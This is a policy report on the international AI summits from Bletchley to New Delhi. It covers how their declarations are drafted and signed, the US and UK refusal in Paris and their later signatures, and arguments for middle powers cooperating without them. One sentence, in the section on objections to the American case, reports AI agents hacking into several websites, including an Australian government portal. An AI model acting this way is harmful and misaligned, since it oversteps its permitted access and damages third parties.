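# International AI agreements when the United States and the United Kingdom stay out

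## The AI summits and how their declarations are made

The AI summits are intergovernmental meetings on artificial intelligence. Governments have met at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026), and a fifth summit will follow in Geneva in June 2027. Heads of government and ministers attend, alongside companies, researchers and campaign groups. Each summit has produced a declaration, a joint political text that sets out aims and has no legal force. A government endorses or signs a declaration (the words mean the same here) by adding its name to the list underneath.

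In Paris, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the declaration, each for its own reasons, while about 60 other countries, including China, signed it. A year later, both governments signed the New Delhi declaration, according to the list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). Most of the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, are American, and the British government started the summit series, so their refusal in Paris raised the question of what a declaration is worth without them. The New Delhi text contained no concrete commitments, as AFP reported in Daily Sabah (2026), which raised the further question of what had been given up to get them back. Comparing the two summits gives only a rough idea of how the two governments' participation affects a declaration, because the host and the agenda also changed.

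### The series so far

The British government convened the first summit, the AI Safety Summit, on 1 and 2 November 2023. It covered only the risks of frontier AI, from misuse in cyberattacks and biology to models that escape human control. It was also small, with about 150 people attending, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the resulting text, which appears in full in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) reports that the hosts also announced the next two summits on the first day, with South Korea to hold a small, mostly virtual one in six months and France to hold the one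 after that.

South Korea and the United Kingdom jointly hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, partly by video link. They added "innovation" and "inclusivity" to the original theme of safety. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), records a complaint at the time that the new topics diluted what had set Bletchley apart from other AI meetings. Seoul produced two main texts, each with its own signatories, and both texts appear in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration on the first day. Ministers of 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer and more technical statement on the second.

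France, with India as co-chair, made the third summit much bigger and moved its focus further from safety. The AI Action Summit, held on 10 and 11 February 2025, drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit* (CSIS). President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce more than €109 billion of investment in French AI. Safety, which had been the whole agenda at Bletchley, came under "trust in AI", one of five topics in Paris; the others were AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance.

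India called the fourth meeting the AI Impact Summit and made development its theme, focusing on how poorer countries could obtain and use AI. The declaration has seven "chakras", or pillars, including skills, energy efficiency, science and what the drafters called democratizing AI resources. Ninety countries, the EU and the United Nations' International Fund for Agricultural Development have endorsed it. The endorsers include Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and the United States and Cuba, which suggests that the text asked little of them.

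The participants at Bletchley meant to meet every six months, but the gaps between summits have grown from six months to nine and then to a year, and the next will be sixteen months. Switzerland has set the Geneva summit for 21 and 22 June 2027, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

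### Why the counts differ

Sources differ on how many countries signed in Paris. *Paris Summit* (The Brussels Times, 2025) gives 58 countries, and *58 countries except US,UK sign Paris Summit statement for inclusive AI* (South Asia Times, 2025) gives 58 countries and 15 institutions. CSIS gives 61 "countries and regional blocs", and Climate Action gives 63 signatories, of which 61 are countries.

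Much of the confusion over the number of signatories comes from the first list, which the Élysée, the French president's office, published on the day the summit closed, under its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The list has 73 numbered entries. The first 58 are countries, but Estonia appears twice, so only 57 countries were listed that day. The other 15 entries include the United Nations, the OECD, a European consumer organisation, the Paris university Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face. A day later, the Canadian prime minister's office released a version through CNW (2025) that lists Estonia once and adds Cambodia, bringing the number of countries to 58. Of the 15 institutions, it keeps only the European Union and the African Union Commission. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the Élysée had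 said more countries might sign in the hours after the event. Late signatures probably account for the higher totals, and "about 60" covers every version.

The New Delhi total rose because India kept the list open. The state broadcaster reported 88 countries and organisations on 21 February 2026 (News On AIR, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Three days later, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought it to 91, according to the news agency IANS (*91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026). Global Government Forum counted 89 countries and the EU, which is the same 91 without the UN fund (*Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, 2026). The ministry's list now has 92 entries. New Zealand had also joined an earlier declaration late, signing up to the Bletchley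 Declaration almost a year after that summit.

These totals are a poor measure of how much governments agree, because they depend heavily on whom the host invites and which text one counts. CSIS lists 29 signatories for Bletchley and 11 for Seoul, so the number seems to fall. If it had used the Seoul ministers' statement, the second figure would have been 28.

### From draft to list of names

The host government of a summit drafts a declaration and circulates it, other governments send comments, the host finalizes the text, and governments then decide whether to sign it. Diplomats do most of this out of public view. The European Union is a useful exception, because its executive, the European Commission, signs for it only after the member governments have agreed, and they deal with the matter in dated papers of the Council, where they sit.

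The EU's process for the Paris summit took eleven weeks. On 19 November 2024, the Commission told member governments that it wanted to endorse whatever statements the summit produced, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). It said these would be "non-binding instruments", the EU's term for texts that create no legal duties. On 2 December, the Council gave it permission to negotiate. Officials from the member states reviewed successive drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January and sent written comments. The Commission presented the final version on 4 February, six days before the summit opened.

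On 5 February the Council Secretariat emailed the capitals the Council of the European Union's *Written Procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which asked for a yes-or-no vote by noon the next day. The Secretariat then extended the deadline twice. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that every delegation had voted in favour by 7:09 that evening. Italy attached a reservation. The statement announced a "major Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator", and the Italian government wanted to decide later whether to join because it did not yet have enough details about the platform.

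The text was nearly final at that point, and the negotiations that continued in the last few days were over single sentences. The version of 7 February, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), still gives the number of participating countries as "XX". In its fourth paragraph, the participants declare that they have worked towards a map of existing areas of AI governance. In the version that the Élysée released four days later, they only take note of discussions in other international forums. That version also has a new footnote listing the nine founding members of the public interest platform, not including Italy.

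The process was faster for the New Delhi declaration. On 15 January 2026 the Commission announced its intention to discuss a declaration, according to the Austrian Parliament's register entry, *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026). On 10 February member states received a revised draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which used "A", "B" and "C" as placeholders for the endorsing countries. On 13 February the Secretariat circulated the text for endorsement in the Council of the European Union's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026). The EU ambassadors had the decision on their agenda for 18 February, one day before the date on the declaration, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026). The substance did not change between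 the 13 February draft and the published declaration; the editors only corrected some English and removed the blank for the number of countries. On 20 February the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) named Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen as the person who would endorse the declaration for the Union.

Negotiations over both summits' declarations were nearly finished before the leaders arrived. A government that dislikes a draft can try to change it in the weeks before a summit, but at the summit it can do little except sign or decline to sign.

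### Consensus, vote and open list

"Consensus" has a stricter meaning in diplomacy than it does when officials use it to describe these declarations. How much a country can affect a declaration by refusing to endorse it depends on which meaning applies.

A body adopts a text by consensus when no participant objects. The United Nations General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI this way in March 2024, and the leaders at Seoul welcomed it as a text adopted by consensus. Where a body works only by consensus, a single determined objector can stop a text or have it rewritten. In a vote, the objector can lose, and a text that satisfies the rule for adoption becomes the decision of the whole body, including the members who voted against it.

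An AI summit has no membership, charter or voting rules, so no body exists to adopt a declaration. The host publishes a text, and the governments that agree with it add their names. The list is open, and the declaration places no commitment, even a political one, on governments that have not signed. If a government refuses to sign, the host still publishes the text. Diplomats call the result a non-consensus declaration.

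Paris was not the first AI summit where a participating government declined to sign the declaration. China sent a delegation to the ministers' session in Seoul, and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists it among the main participants in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024). The Independent reported that China did not sign the ministers' statement, and the other governments issued it without China. The same thing happened in a separate series of summits on military AI, where China endorsed the first text in The Hague in 2023 but declined to endorse the second in Seoul in 2024. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, accepted this, saying "we will never have the whole world on board", as quoted in DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*.

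Every country represented at Bletchley signed the declaration, so the British government could simply head its list "the countries represented". The event looked like a consensus, although no rule had required one. This may be part of why the absence of the United States and the United Kingdom from the list of signatories in Paris drew so much attention.

A government can still gain some influence under an open list by being willing to refuse. Hosts want long lists with important names, so a government whose name the host badly wants can ask for changes during the weeks when the draft is open for comment. Its influence depends on how much the host is willing to concede for one more signature.

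Hosts can also issue a chair's summary, which needs no signatures but commits only the chair. The British government issued one at Bletchley alongside the declaration, and it included points that the 28 countries and the EU had not put in their joint text. For instance, it recorded that several participants expected voluntary commitments to need a legal footing in time. It also recorded a suggestion that in some circumstances governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer has proved it safe.

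### Four levels of result

A long list of signatories and warm language are weak evidence that a summit achieved anything. Its results fall into four levels, and a declaration that is strong at one level may have no substance at the next.

The lowest level is a text in which governments state shared aims or concerns, as they did at Bletchley when they warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. At this level, no government has promised to do anything specific, but officials can later cite the wording at home or build on it in the next negotiation.

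Next is a specific promise by a named party, which an outsider could later check to see who made it and whether they kept it. At Bletchley, a group of countries and companies agreed that governments would test the next generation of models before release, but they did so in a separate statement with fewer participants than the declaration. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at Seoul were also a separate document. The Paris platform only partly meets this standard. It had nine named founders, but Italy's reservation suggests that even governments about to endorse the text could not tell what they would be joining.

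The third level is an institution with staff, or at least a standing arrangement, that keeps working after the delegates leave. The clearest cases are the AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced theirs around the time of the Bletchley summit, and CSIS reports that by the Seoul summit, Japan, South Korea and Canada had said they would follow. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to link such institutes in a network, which the UK government said would share information about models and monitor safety incidents.

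The fourth level is changed behaviour, such as when a company submits a model for testing that it would otherwise have released untested, or a government passes a rule it would not otherwise have passed. The other three levels are meant to lead to this one, which is the hardest to establish. CSIS notes that many of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had complied with them by February 2025. But some of those companies had published safety policies before the Bletchley summit, so compliance alone does not prove that a summit changed what they did.

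An outcome is meaningful if it reaches at least the second level. By that standard, a declaration with 92 signatories and no commitments counts for less than a one-page agreement between a few governments and companies on something that others can check.

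## Why the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign in Paris

The American and British governments had different objections to the Paris declaration. The US administration opposes international governance of AI in general. It also reportedly disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, according to CSIS. The British government said it agreed with much of the text but wanted more on global governance and national security.

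### The American argument

The US government did not immediately explain its refusal, according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. The best guide to its thinking is the speech Vice President JD Vance gave at the summit on 11 February 2025, shortly before the refusal became public. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He promised that the administration would keep American AI the world's standard, avoid excessive regulation, keep AI free of "ideological bias", and make sure workers gained from it.

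Vance compared AI with the steam engine and argued that a revolution on that scale depends on people taking risks, which heavy regulation deters. He said that those calling most aggressively for regulation were very often companies that already had an advantage in the market, so governments should ask whether a safety rule that such a company wants would benefit the public or the company. Large companies can afford to comply with rules more easily than small ones. Vance's example was the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which he said left smaller firms with endless legal bills and led some to block users in the EU.

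He also attacked the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, because he believes its rules on misinformation keep adults from reading opinions that governments dislike. He said the United States "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. He did not name China, whose vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, was sitting nearby, but he warned that countries that buy cheap, subsidized technology from authoritarian governments give those governments a way into their information systems.

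Vance asked for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI instead of strangling it. A year later in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and led the US delegation, took a harder line and argued it more fully than Vance had. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said that the administration "totally" rejected global governance of AI.

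He began by saying that different peoples have different needs, so AI governance "must be local". He then argued that most countries' main problem is adopting AI too slowly. Developing countries in particular lack the money for data centers and chips, and the technical skill to put AI to use. He said international bodies make this worse, because a preoccupation with risk gives officials an excuse to centralize control. That slows adoption, protects established companies and shuts poorer countries out of the AI economy. It also makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyrannical control". As a warning, he cited nuclear power, whose potential to bring abundance people failed to realize for decades out of fear.

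Kratsios concluded that a country should buy the best available technology now, while its companies develop their own, and keep the infrastructure and data within its borders. He called this "real AI sovereignty" and said it did not require joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic" or that sacrificed national self-determination.

This argument is most persuasive for a country with few data centers and little money to build them. A declaration like the one in Paris gives such a country almost nothing it can use, whereas a loan for computing equipment or a team of engineers would help right away.

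Kratsios supported some regulation. He said that the public would trust AI only if governments had frameworks to protect its interests, and that companies needed clear rules for each sector. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that President Macron had made a similar point about trust when he closed the Paris summit. Macron also wanted less red tape, but he argued that people would reject AI as unreliable without regulation. The US and French governments therefore disagree about how much regulation AI needs, but they disagree even more about whether any of it should be international.

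### What Washington offers instead

The main American alternative is the American AI Exports Program, which helps other countries build on American chips, cloud computing and models. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists several additions Kratsios announced in New Delhi. The Commerce Department will include a partner country's own leading AI companies in the package that country buys. The Treasury is starting a fund at the World Bank, and other US agencies have new lending programs. A branch of the Peace Corps will send technical volunteers, and the US standards agency will help develop common standards for AI agents.

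Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank, accepts part of the reasoning behind this offer, agreeing that most countries cannot build every layer of AI technology themselves. But Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies advise countries to spread their dependence over several suppliers and partners, while the US program encourages them to build on American technology. Kratsios did not discuss the risk that a decision in Washington could cut a country off from the best models even if it owns its data centers. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords raised recent US restrictions on foreigners' access to certain advanced models.

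The second alternative is Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that aims to secure the supply chains for chips and AI and make them less dependent on China. India joined on the sidelines of the New Delhi summit (Fortune, 2026); the United Kingdom was already a member. The European Commission signed the group's founding declaration for the EU in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Bean counts 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan as members after that month's summit in Washington (*The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*).

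At the same summit, 35 economies signed a joint statement on "AI opportunity". The statement commits them to regulation that favors innovation, joint research on energy and minerals, and cooperation on chip supplies, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). In November, the United States, the United Kingdom and eight other members signed another declaration in San Francisco. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the announcement, which proposes five working groups, including one on security and resilience.

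These texts resemble the summit declarations that Kratsios dismissed. Bean defends Pax Silica but reports that critics call it non-binding, unfocused and centered on the United States. The working groups could become a lasting arrangement, but the November announcement only proposed them. Washington is evidently willing to sign multilateral statements of aims when it chooses the partners and the subject, and the subject is growth and supply chains.

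The United States is also willing to make narrow agreements with a rival. In September 2026, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a hotline for alerting each other's governments to high-risk AI incidents, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Trump ruled out deeper cooperation with China because he was concerned that the United States would lose its lead: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Vance and Kratsios gave foreign audiences a different reason, arguing that global governance would hurt everyone, poorer countries most of all.

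### Objections to the American case

The principle that governance must be local is hard to reconcile with Vance's attack on European law, since EU regulation is local governance for people in the EU. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green make a similar point about speech in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*. If the United States puts its own interests first, they argue, it must accept that other nations may do the same, including when they regulate what people can publish. An American official could reply that the United States objects only to laws that burden American companies. But in a country that relies on American AI, almost any AI law will burden American companies, so this exception would leave the country little room to govern AI locally.

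The argument about established companies has some force, because compliance costs fall harder on small firms. Tasioulas and colleagues accept the concern but say that a government that took it seriously would also enforce competition law against the largest companies. They point out that the Paris declaration's priorities included preventing market concentration and making AI good for workers. Vance was therefore arguing for two of the aims in a text that his government would not sign. Kratsios said that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. For a newcomer competing with them, the price of computing power is probably a much bigger obstacle than a safety test.

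A more basic difficulty is that AI can do harm across borders. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked into several websites in 2026, including an Australian government portal. Australia can punish such an intrusion, but it has little control over how an American company trains and tests its models. Kratsios answered in a speech to the UN Security Council in September 2026 that the US government already works with the leading companies on testing and fixing security flaws, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* (2026). This would protect other countries only if American oversight is good enough, and they have no say in it. Washington has accepted that purely national arrangements do not cover every risk by agreeing to the hotline with China.

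The Paris declaration was not binding and set up no regulator, so much of what Vance and Kratsios said about bureaucracy and central control does not apply to it. A better argument for refusing is that international talks tend to grow, so a government that opposes their direction has a reason to stop early. Kratsios made this argument in the same UN speech, saying that dialogue must not "drift towards global governance", as quoted in News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026). The argument explains the refusal in Paris fairly well, but it makes the signature in New Delhi harder to explain.

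### The British reasons

Prime Minister Keir Starmer's office gave the first British explanation on the day the summit ended. A spokesman said the declaration did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). He added that it gave too little "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security. The minister responsible was vaguer, saying there were areas "that we didn't quite agree with", according to MLex's *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*.

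Ministers later repeated the points about governance and national security to Parliament in almost identical words. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of 26 February, Vallance (2025) said that Britain had worked closely with the French team, agreed with much of the declaration, and would take part in all future summits. In July, Baroness Twycross, another minister, gave the same two reasons in a letter to a member of the House of Lords who had asked about the refusal (Twycross, 2025). She added that the government still intended to legislate on AI, as part of a "broader global approach to AI security".

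Neither minister identified a faulty passage or described wording that Britain would have accepted. Vallance was asked whether the government would propose amendments, but he did not answer that part of the question. On the day of the refusal, Starmer's office had spoken of balancing opportunity against security, which sounded somewhat like Vance. The ministers' later answers dropped "opportunity" and mentioned only governance and security, so Britain's complaint was now more clearly that the declaration did too little.

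People outside the government also thought that the declaration did too little. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said that the text failed to build on the safety commitments of earlier summits and had no means of holding companies accountable, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. CSIS reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign because it found the declaration vague and unambitious. Britain had founded the summit series, so if it had signed a text with little about those dangers, other governments could have concluded that it accepted the shift away from them. Days after the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits the emphasis on national security in its explanation for not signing.

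Britain did sign two other documents in Paris, joining a coalition for sustainable AI, which deals with the technology's environmental effects, and backing a statement on cybersecurity. It was therefore willing to cooperate on particular subjects, including sustainability, even though the main declaration's wording on that subject had reportedly annoyed Washington. Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital thought such initiatives mattered more than the declaration. He told Computer Weekly that the meetings that count are those that result in "institutions, money, change and delivery".

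### The charge that London followed Washington

Many critics did not believe the official reasons. Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, said it was unclear whether the British government objected to any particular passage or was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". Tasioulas and colleagues thought the refusal appeared to come from strategic alignment with the United States and an existing British preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* notes that many people saw the refusal as a reversal, because the governing Labour Party had planned to regulate AI.

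The British government denied that it was following the American lead. "This isn't about the US," Starmer's spokesman said. The Irish Examiner reports that, when journalists asked about this, a spokesperson said the government was "not aware of the US reasons or position". That reply is hard to take at face value, because Vance had publicly set out American views earlier that day and the press was already reporting that Washington disliked the wording.

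The evidence from Paris does not settle whether Britain made its decision independently or followed the United States. The two countries refused together, and Britain had reasons to avoid annoying a new American administration. But Britain's stated complaint was nearly the opposite of the American one, and Britain joined the sustainability coalition anyway. The difference in reasons is only weak evidence of independence, because a government trying to hide that it was following the United States might also have chosen its own complaint. Britain's comments on the French drafts would be much better evidence, since they would show whether it had asked for stronger language on security before it refused.

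Critics also said the refusal damaged Britain's standing as the founder of the summit series. In *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), the fact-checking charity Full Fact said the government risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" on safe and trustworthy AI. Adam Leon Smith of BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, cited a survey in which 88% of technology experts said it was important for the government to lead on global ethical standards. The survey was from the year before the summit, so it cannot show that the refusal weakened British leadership. Britain also kept its place in the series, sending its deputy prime minister to the New Delhi summit a year later.

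### Why both signed in New Delhi

Neither government's main public statements at the New Delhi summit explain why it signed the declaration. Kratsios's speech and the White House's account of the summit do not mention the declaration. *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026), which the UK government published three days before the date on the declaration, does not mention it either. It lists Britain's aims for the week as growth, jobs, better public services and help for developing countries. The help included support for AI in 40 African languages and a computing center in Cape Town, as part of a £58 million program. David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, spoke of "baking in robust and fair safety standards". According to Eastern Eye, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in India that governance and responsible use must remain central.

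Brookings suggests that the United States signed the New Delhi declaration because the text refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks. The administration may be open to cooperation of that kind while it rejects global governance through binding rules and new international bodies.

That makes the two positions logically compatible, but it does not explain why Washington signed the New Delhi declaration and refused the Paris one, which was also non-binding. The content or the politics around it must have mattered. The New Delhi summit's development theme matched what the United States promises through its exports program. Washington also had reason to please India, which was joining Pax Silica that week. Even so, the signature does not fit Kratsios's earlier statement to the delegates that putting their people first did not mean joining purely symbolic efforts, because the declaration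 contained no concrete commitments.

The United States continued to oppose global AI governance after the signature. At the Pax Silica summit on 25 June, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau called for governments to "dispel the myth of AI global governance", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The US government then prepared to press the G20 group of large economies not to create AI oversight bodies, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026). In November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

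Britain's decision to sign in New Delhi is harder to reconcile with its reasons for refusing in Paris. If the Paris declaration was too vague about global governance, so is the New Delhi declaration, which is built on voluntary frameworks. On security, the New Delhi text, as quoted by Brookings, calls "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the foundation of trust and of economic benefits. That concerns the reliability of AI products more than the national security threats that British ministers had wanted the Paris text to address. Britain would probably have refused again if it had applied the same test in New Delhi.

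Britain's decision therefore had some other cause. It refused when the United States refused and signed when the United States signed, as one would expect if it were following Washington. But the text it signed required so little that many governments with no wish to please Trump signed it too. Britain may also have decided that refusing a second time would do it more harm than signing a weak text, particularly in its relations with India, where it was seeking investment and trade.

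By the summer of 2026, the two governments described international cooperation very differently. On 23 June, two days before Landau's speech, a minister told the House of Lords that Britain was working through the AI summits, the G7, the United Nations and the network of AI security institutes, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Nobody in the exchange mentioned the refusal in Paris or the signature in New Delhi.

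Members pressed the minister on what this cooperation would produce. One asked when Britain would ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which it had signed nearly two years earlier, and whether it would now champion binding obligations, since voluntary commitments had failed. The minister gave no date and stressed that the treaty left countries broad discretion over how to apply it. Another member suggested international rules based on levels of risk, as with atomic energy, which Kratsios had used as a warning against fear. The minister preferred to keep sharing standards with other countries and to stay "agile and nimble".

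Britain refused to sign in Paris partly because the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance. Sixteen months later, a British minister offered the Lords very little clarity on the subject. The last questioner said that any international agreement depended on China and on the Americans, who would rather lead the world than regulate with it, and asked what British sovereignty in AI would mean. The minister replied by listing domestic investments in computing power, British AI companies and new kinds of models.

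## The case for going ahead without them

France, India, Switzerland and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, hold versions of the view that countries willing to cooperate on AI should agree among themselves and let others join later. Some researchers apply the same reasoning to middle powers such as Canada and South Korea. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines middle powers as places that have no frontier developer but have influence as markets, regional rule-makers or participants in international talks.

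The French and Indian approach is clearest in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, which Singh and Verdier, officials of the two countries, released at the Paris summit. It describes a working group of 29 states, six international organizations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups, which the two had chaired for seven months. To find gaps and overlaps, the group mapped the subjects that AI governance should cover. The co-chairs recommend this method, in which countries agree on what needs governing before they design a framework. They add that governance does not always mean regulation and can include codes of conduct, voluntary commitments or open standards. These are much looser than the centralized control that Kratsios warned about in New Delhi.

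The working group's talks on making countries' standards and policies compatible were inconclusive. The group never properly debated whether the world needs a system of AI governance, so the conclusion that it does is Singh and Verdier's own. The group also compiled a review of existing initiatives but did not publish it, because it could not verify what the organizations had said about themselves.

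### Refusing to wait

In November 2025, the United States stayed away from the G20 summit in Johannesburg and declined to join the declaration, which the leaders present adopted anyway. Konstantinos Komaitis defended them in the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, writing that "global cooperation cannot wait for universal participation". If a group waits for everyone, any country whose participation matters can stop it by staying away. Even without a unanimity rule, the host of an AI summit could give a large state a veto by holding back a text until that state accepts it.

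The UN General Assembly faced the same choice shortly before the New Delhi summit, when it appointed 40 experts to a new scientific panel on AI. The American delegate called the panel an overreach and asked for a recorded vote, according to the UN's account of the meeting. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. The Republic reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor. The stakes were fairly low, however, because the panel writes reports and cannot regulate anyone.

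Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has made it a general policy not to wait for countries that stay out. In *Davos 2026*, Carney (2026) called this "variable geometry", meaning that countries with enough in common to act form a different coalition for each problem. On AI, Canada is working with other democracies so that it doesn't have to choose between dominant states and giant cloud companies.

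Switzerland plans to prepare the Geneva summit in a similar way, starting with subjects on which countries already share a vision and want to make progress. Schneider (2026), in *From New Delhi to Geneva*, compares AI with engines. Over 200 years, countries have built up thousands of technical, legal and social norms for engines without a single governing institution, and have harmonized the rules for aircraft more than those for cars. If AI governance develops like this, a large country's refusal to join one agreement need not hold up the rest.

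The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation* concludes that scaling back the summits on military AI until American policy settles "would be a mistake". For civilian AI, Global Partners Digital's *The AI Governance Void* (2026) suggests that willing governments spend the next two years on a few practical subjects: red lines for certain capabilities and uses, transparency guidelines, and standard ways of reporting incidents.

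### Whether such a coalition governs anything

One objection is that countries without frontier developers have nothing to govern. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarize, says people who work on AI governance have misjudged what middle powers can achieve. The EU has repeatedly delayed its AI Act and would find the law politically difficult to enforce against frontier developers. International agreements cannot bind an American government that treats control of its AI industry as a strategic necessity. Leicht concludes that these countries should focus on how people and companies use AI within their borders.

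Schwab and colleagues tested this pessimism by examining the rules of twenty middle-power jurisdictions, including the EU, in four areas: assessing serious risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain capabilities or uses, and reporting incidents. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. The prohibitions covered what people do with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system is capable of, so authorities usually can't act until harm has occurred.

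These findings support much of Leicht's objection, but they also suggest that middle powers have not used the authority they already have. A government does not need American permission to require hospitals to report AI failures or to give its testing institute the power to act on what it finds. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close such gaps at home before the world agrees on which capabilities to prohibit. They think middle powers probably cannot write a binding treaty that constrains the frontier developers.

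A more radical proposal tries to overcome that limit through trade restrictions. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* calls for a binding agreement that would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's population and 20% of its GDP. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with non-members, and impose heavier penalties on any country that pursued dangerous research, up to complete economic isolation. As more countries joined, staying out would become more expensive, until the superpowers preferred to join as well. This would be a big step for governments that have mostly not imposed binding duties on AI developers even at home. The paper also acknowledges that sanctions may not be enough if a superpower believes it is close to a decisive advantage.

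### A common reference for later rules

The weakness of summit declarations matters less if governments later build something stronger on them. Komaitis argues that norms are "sticky" because institutions and technical standards absorb them, so a powerful country that arrives late will find them hard to change. Swiss President Guy Parmelin said the principles in the New Delhi declaration "provide good guidance" for international cooperation and should feed into the UN's talks on AI, according to The Tribune's *Principles established at India AI Impact Summit provide good guidance* (2026). The computer scientist Stuart Russell hopes countries will turn the New Delhi agreements into legally binding protections, according to Swissinfo's *Dozens of countries call for ‘safe, reliable and robust AI’*.

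Schneider gives the most specific account of how a shared text could do this. He led the negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI convention, a treaty that sets out principles on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each country can apply them within its own legal tradition, so national laws would differ in detail but remain compatible, and companies would not face contradictory demands. But a treaty creates legal duties, unlike a summit declaration. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) notes that the New Delhi declaration has no accountability mechanism and recommends that the UN talks add measurable indicators.

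The mapping of twenty jurisdictions gives only limited support to the idea of a common reference. Governments deal with similar subjects, but three-quarters of the binding instruments that Schwab and colleagues found do not define general-purpose AI. Most of the definitions are in guidance and strategy papers, where they have the least legal effect. The concept entered regulation through the EU's AI Act, not through a summit. A vague text can also do harm if it becomes the standard reference, because governments can then more easily reject a more demanding one.

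### Interests of their own

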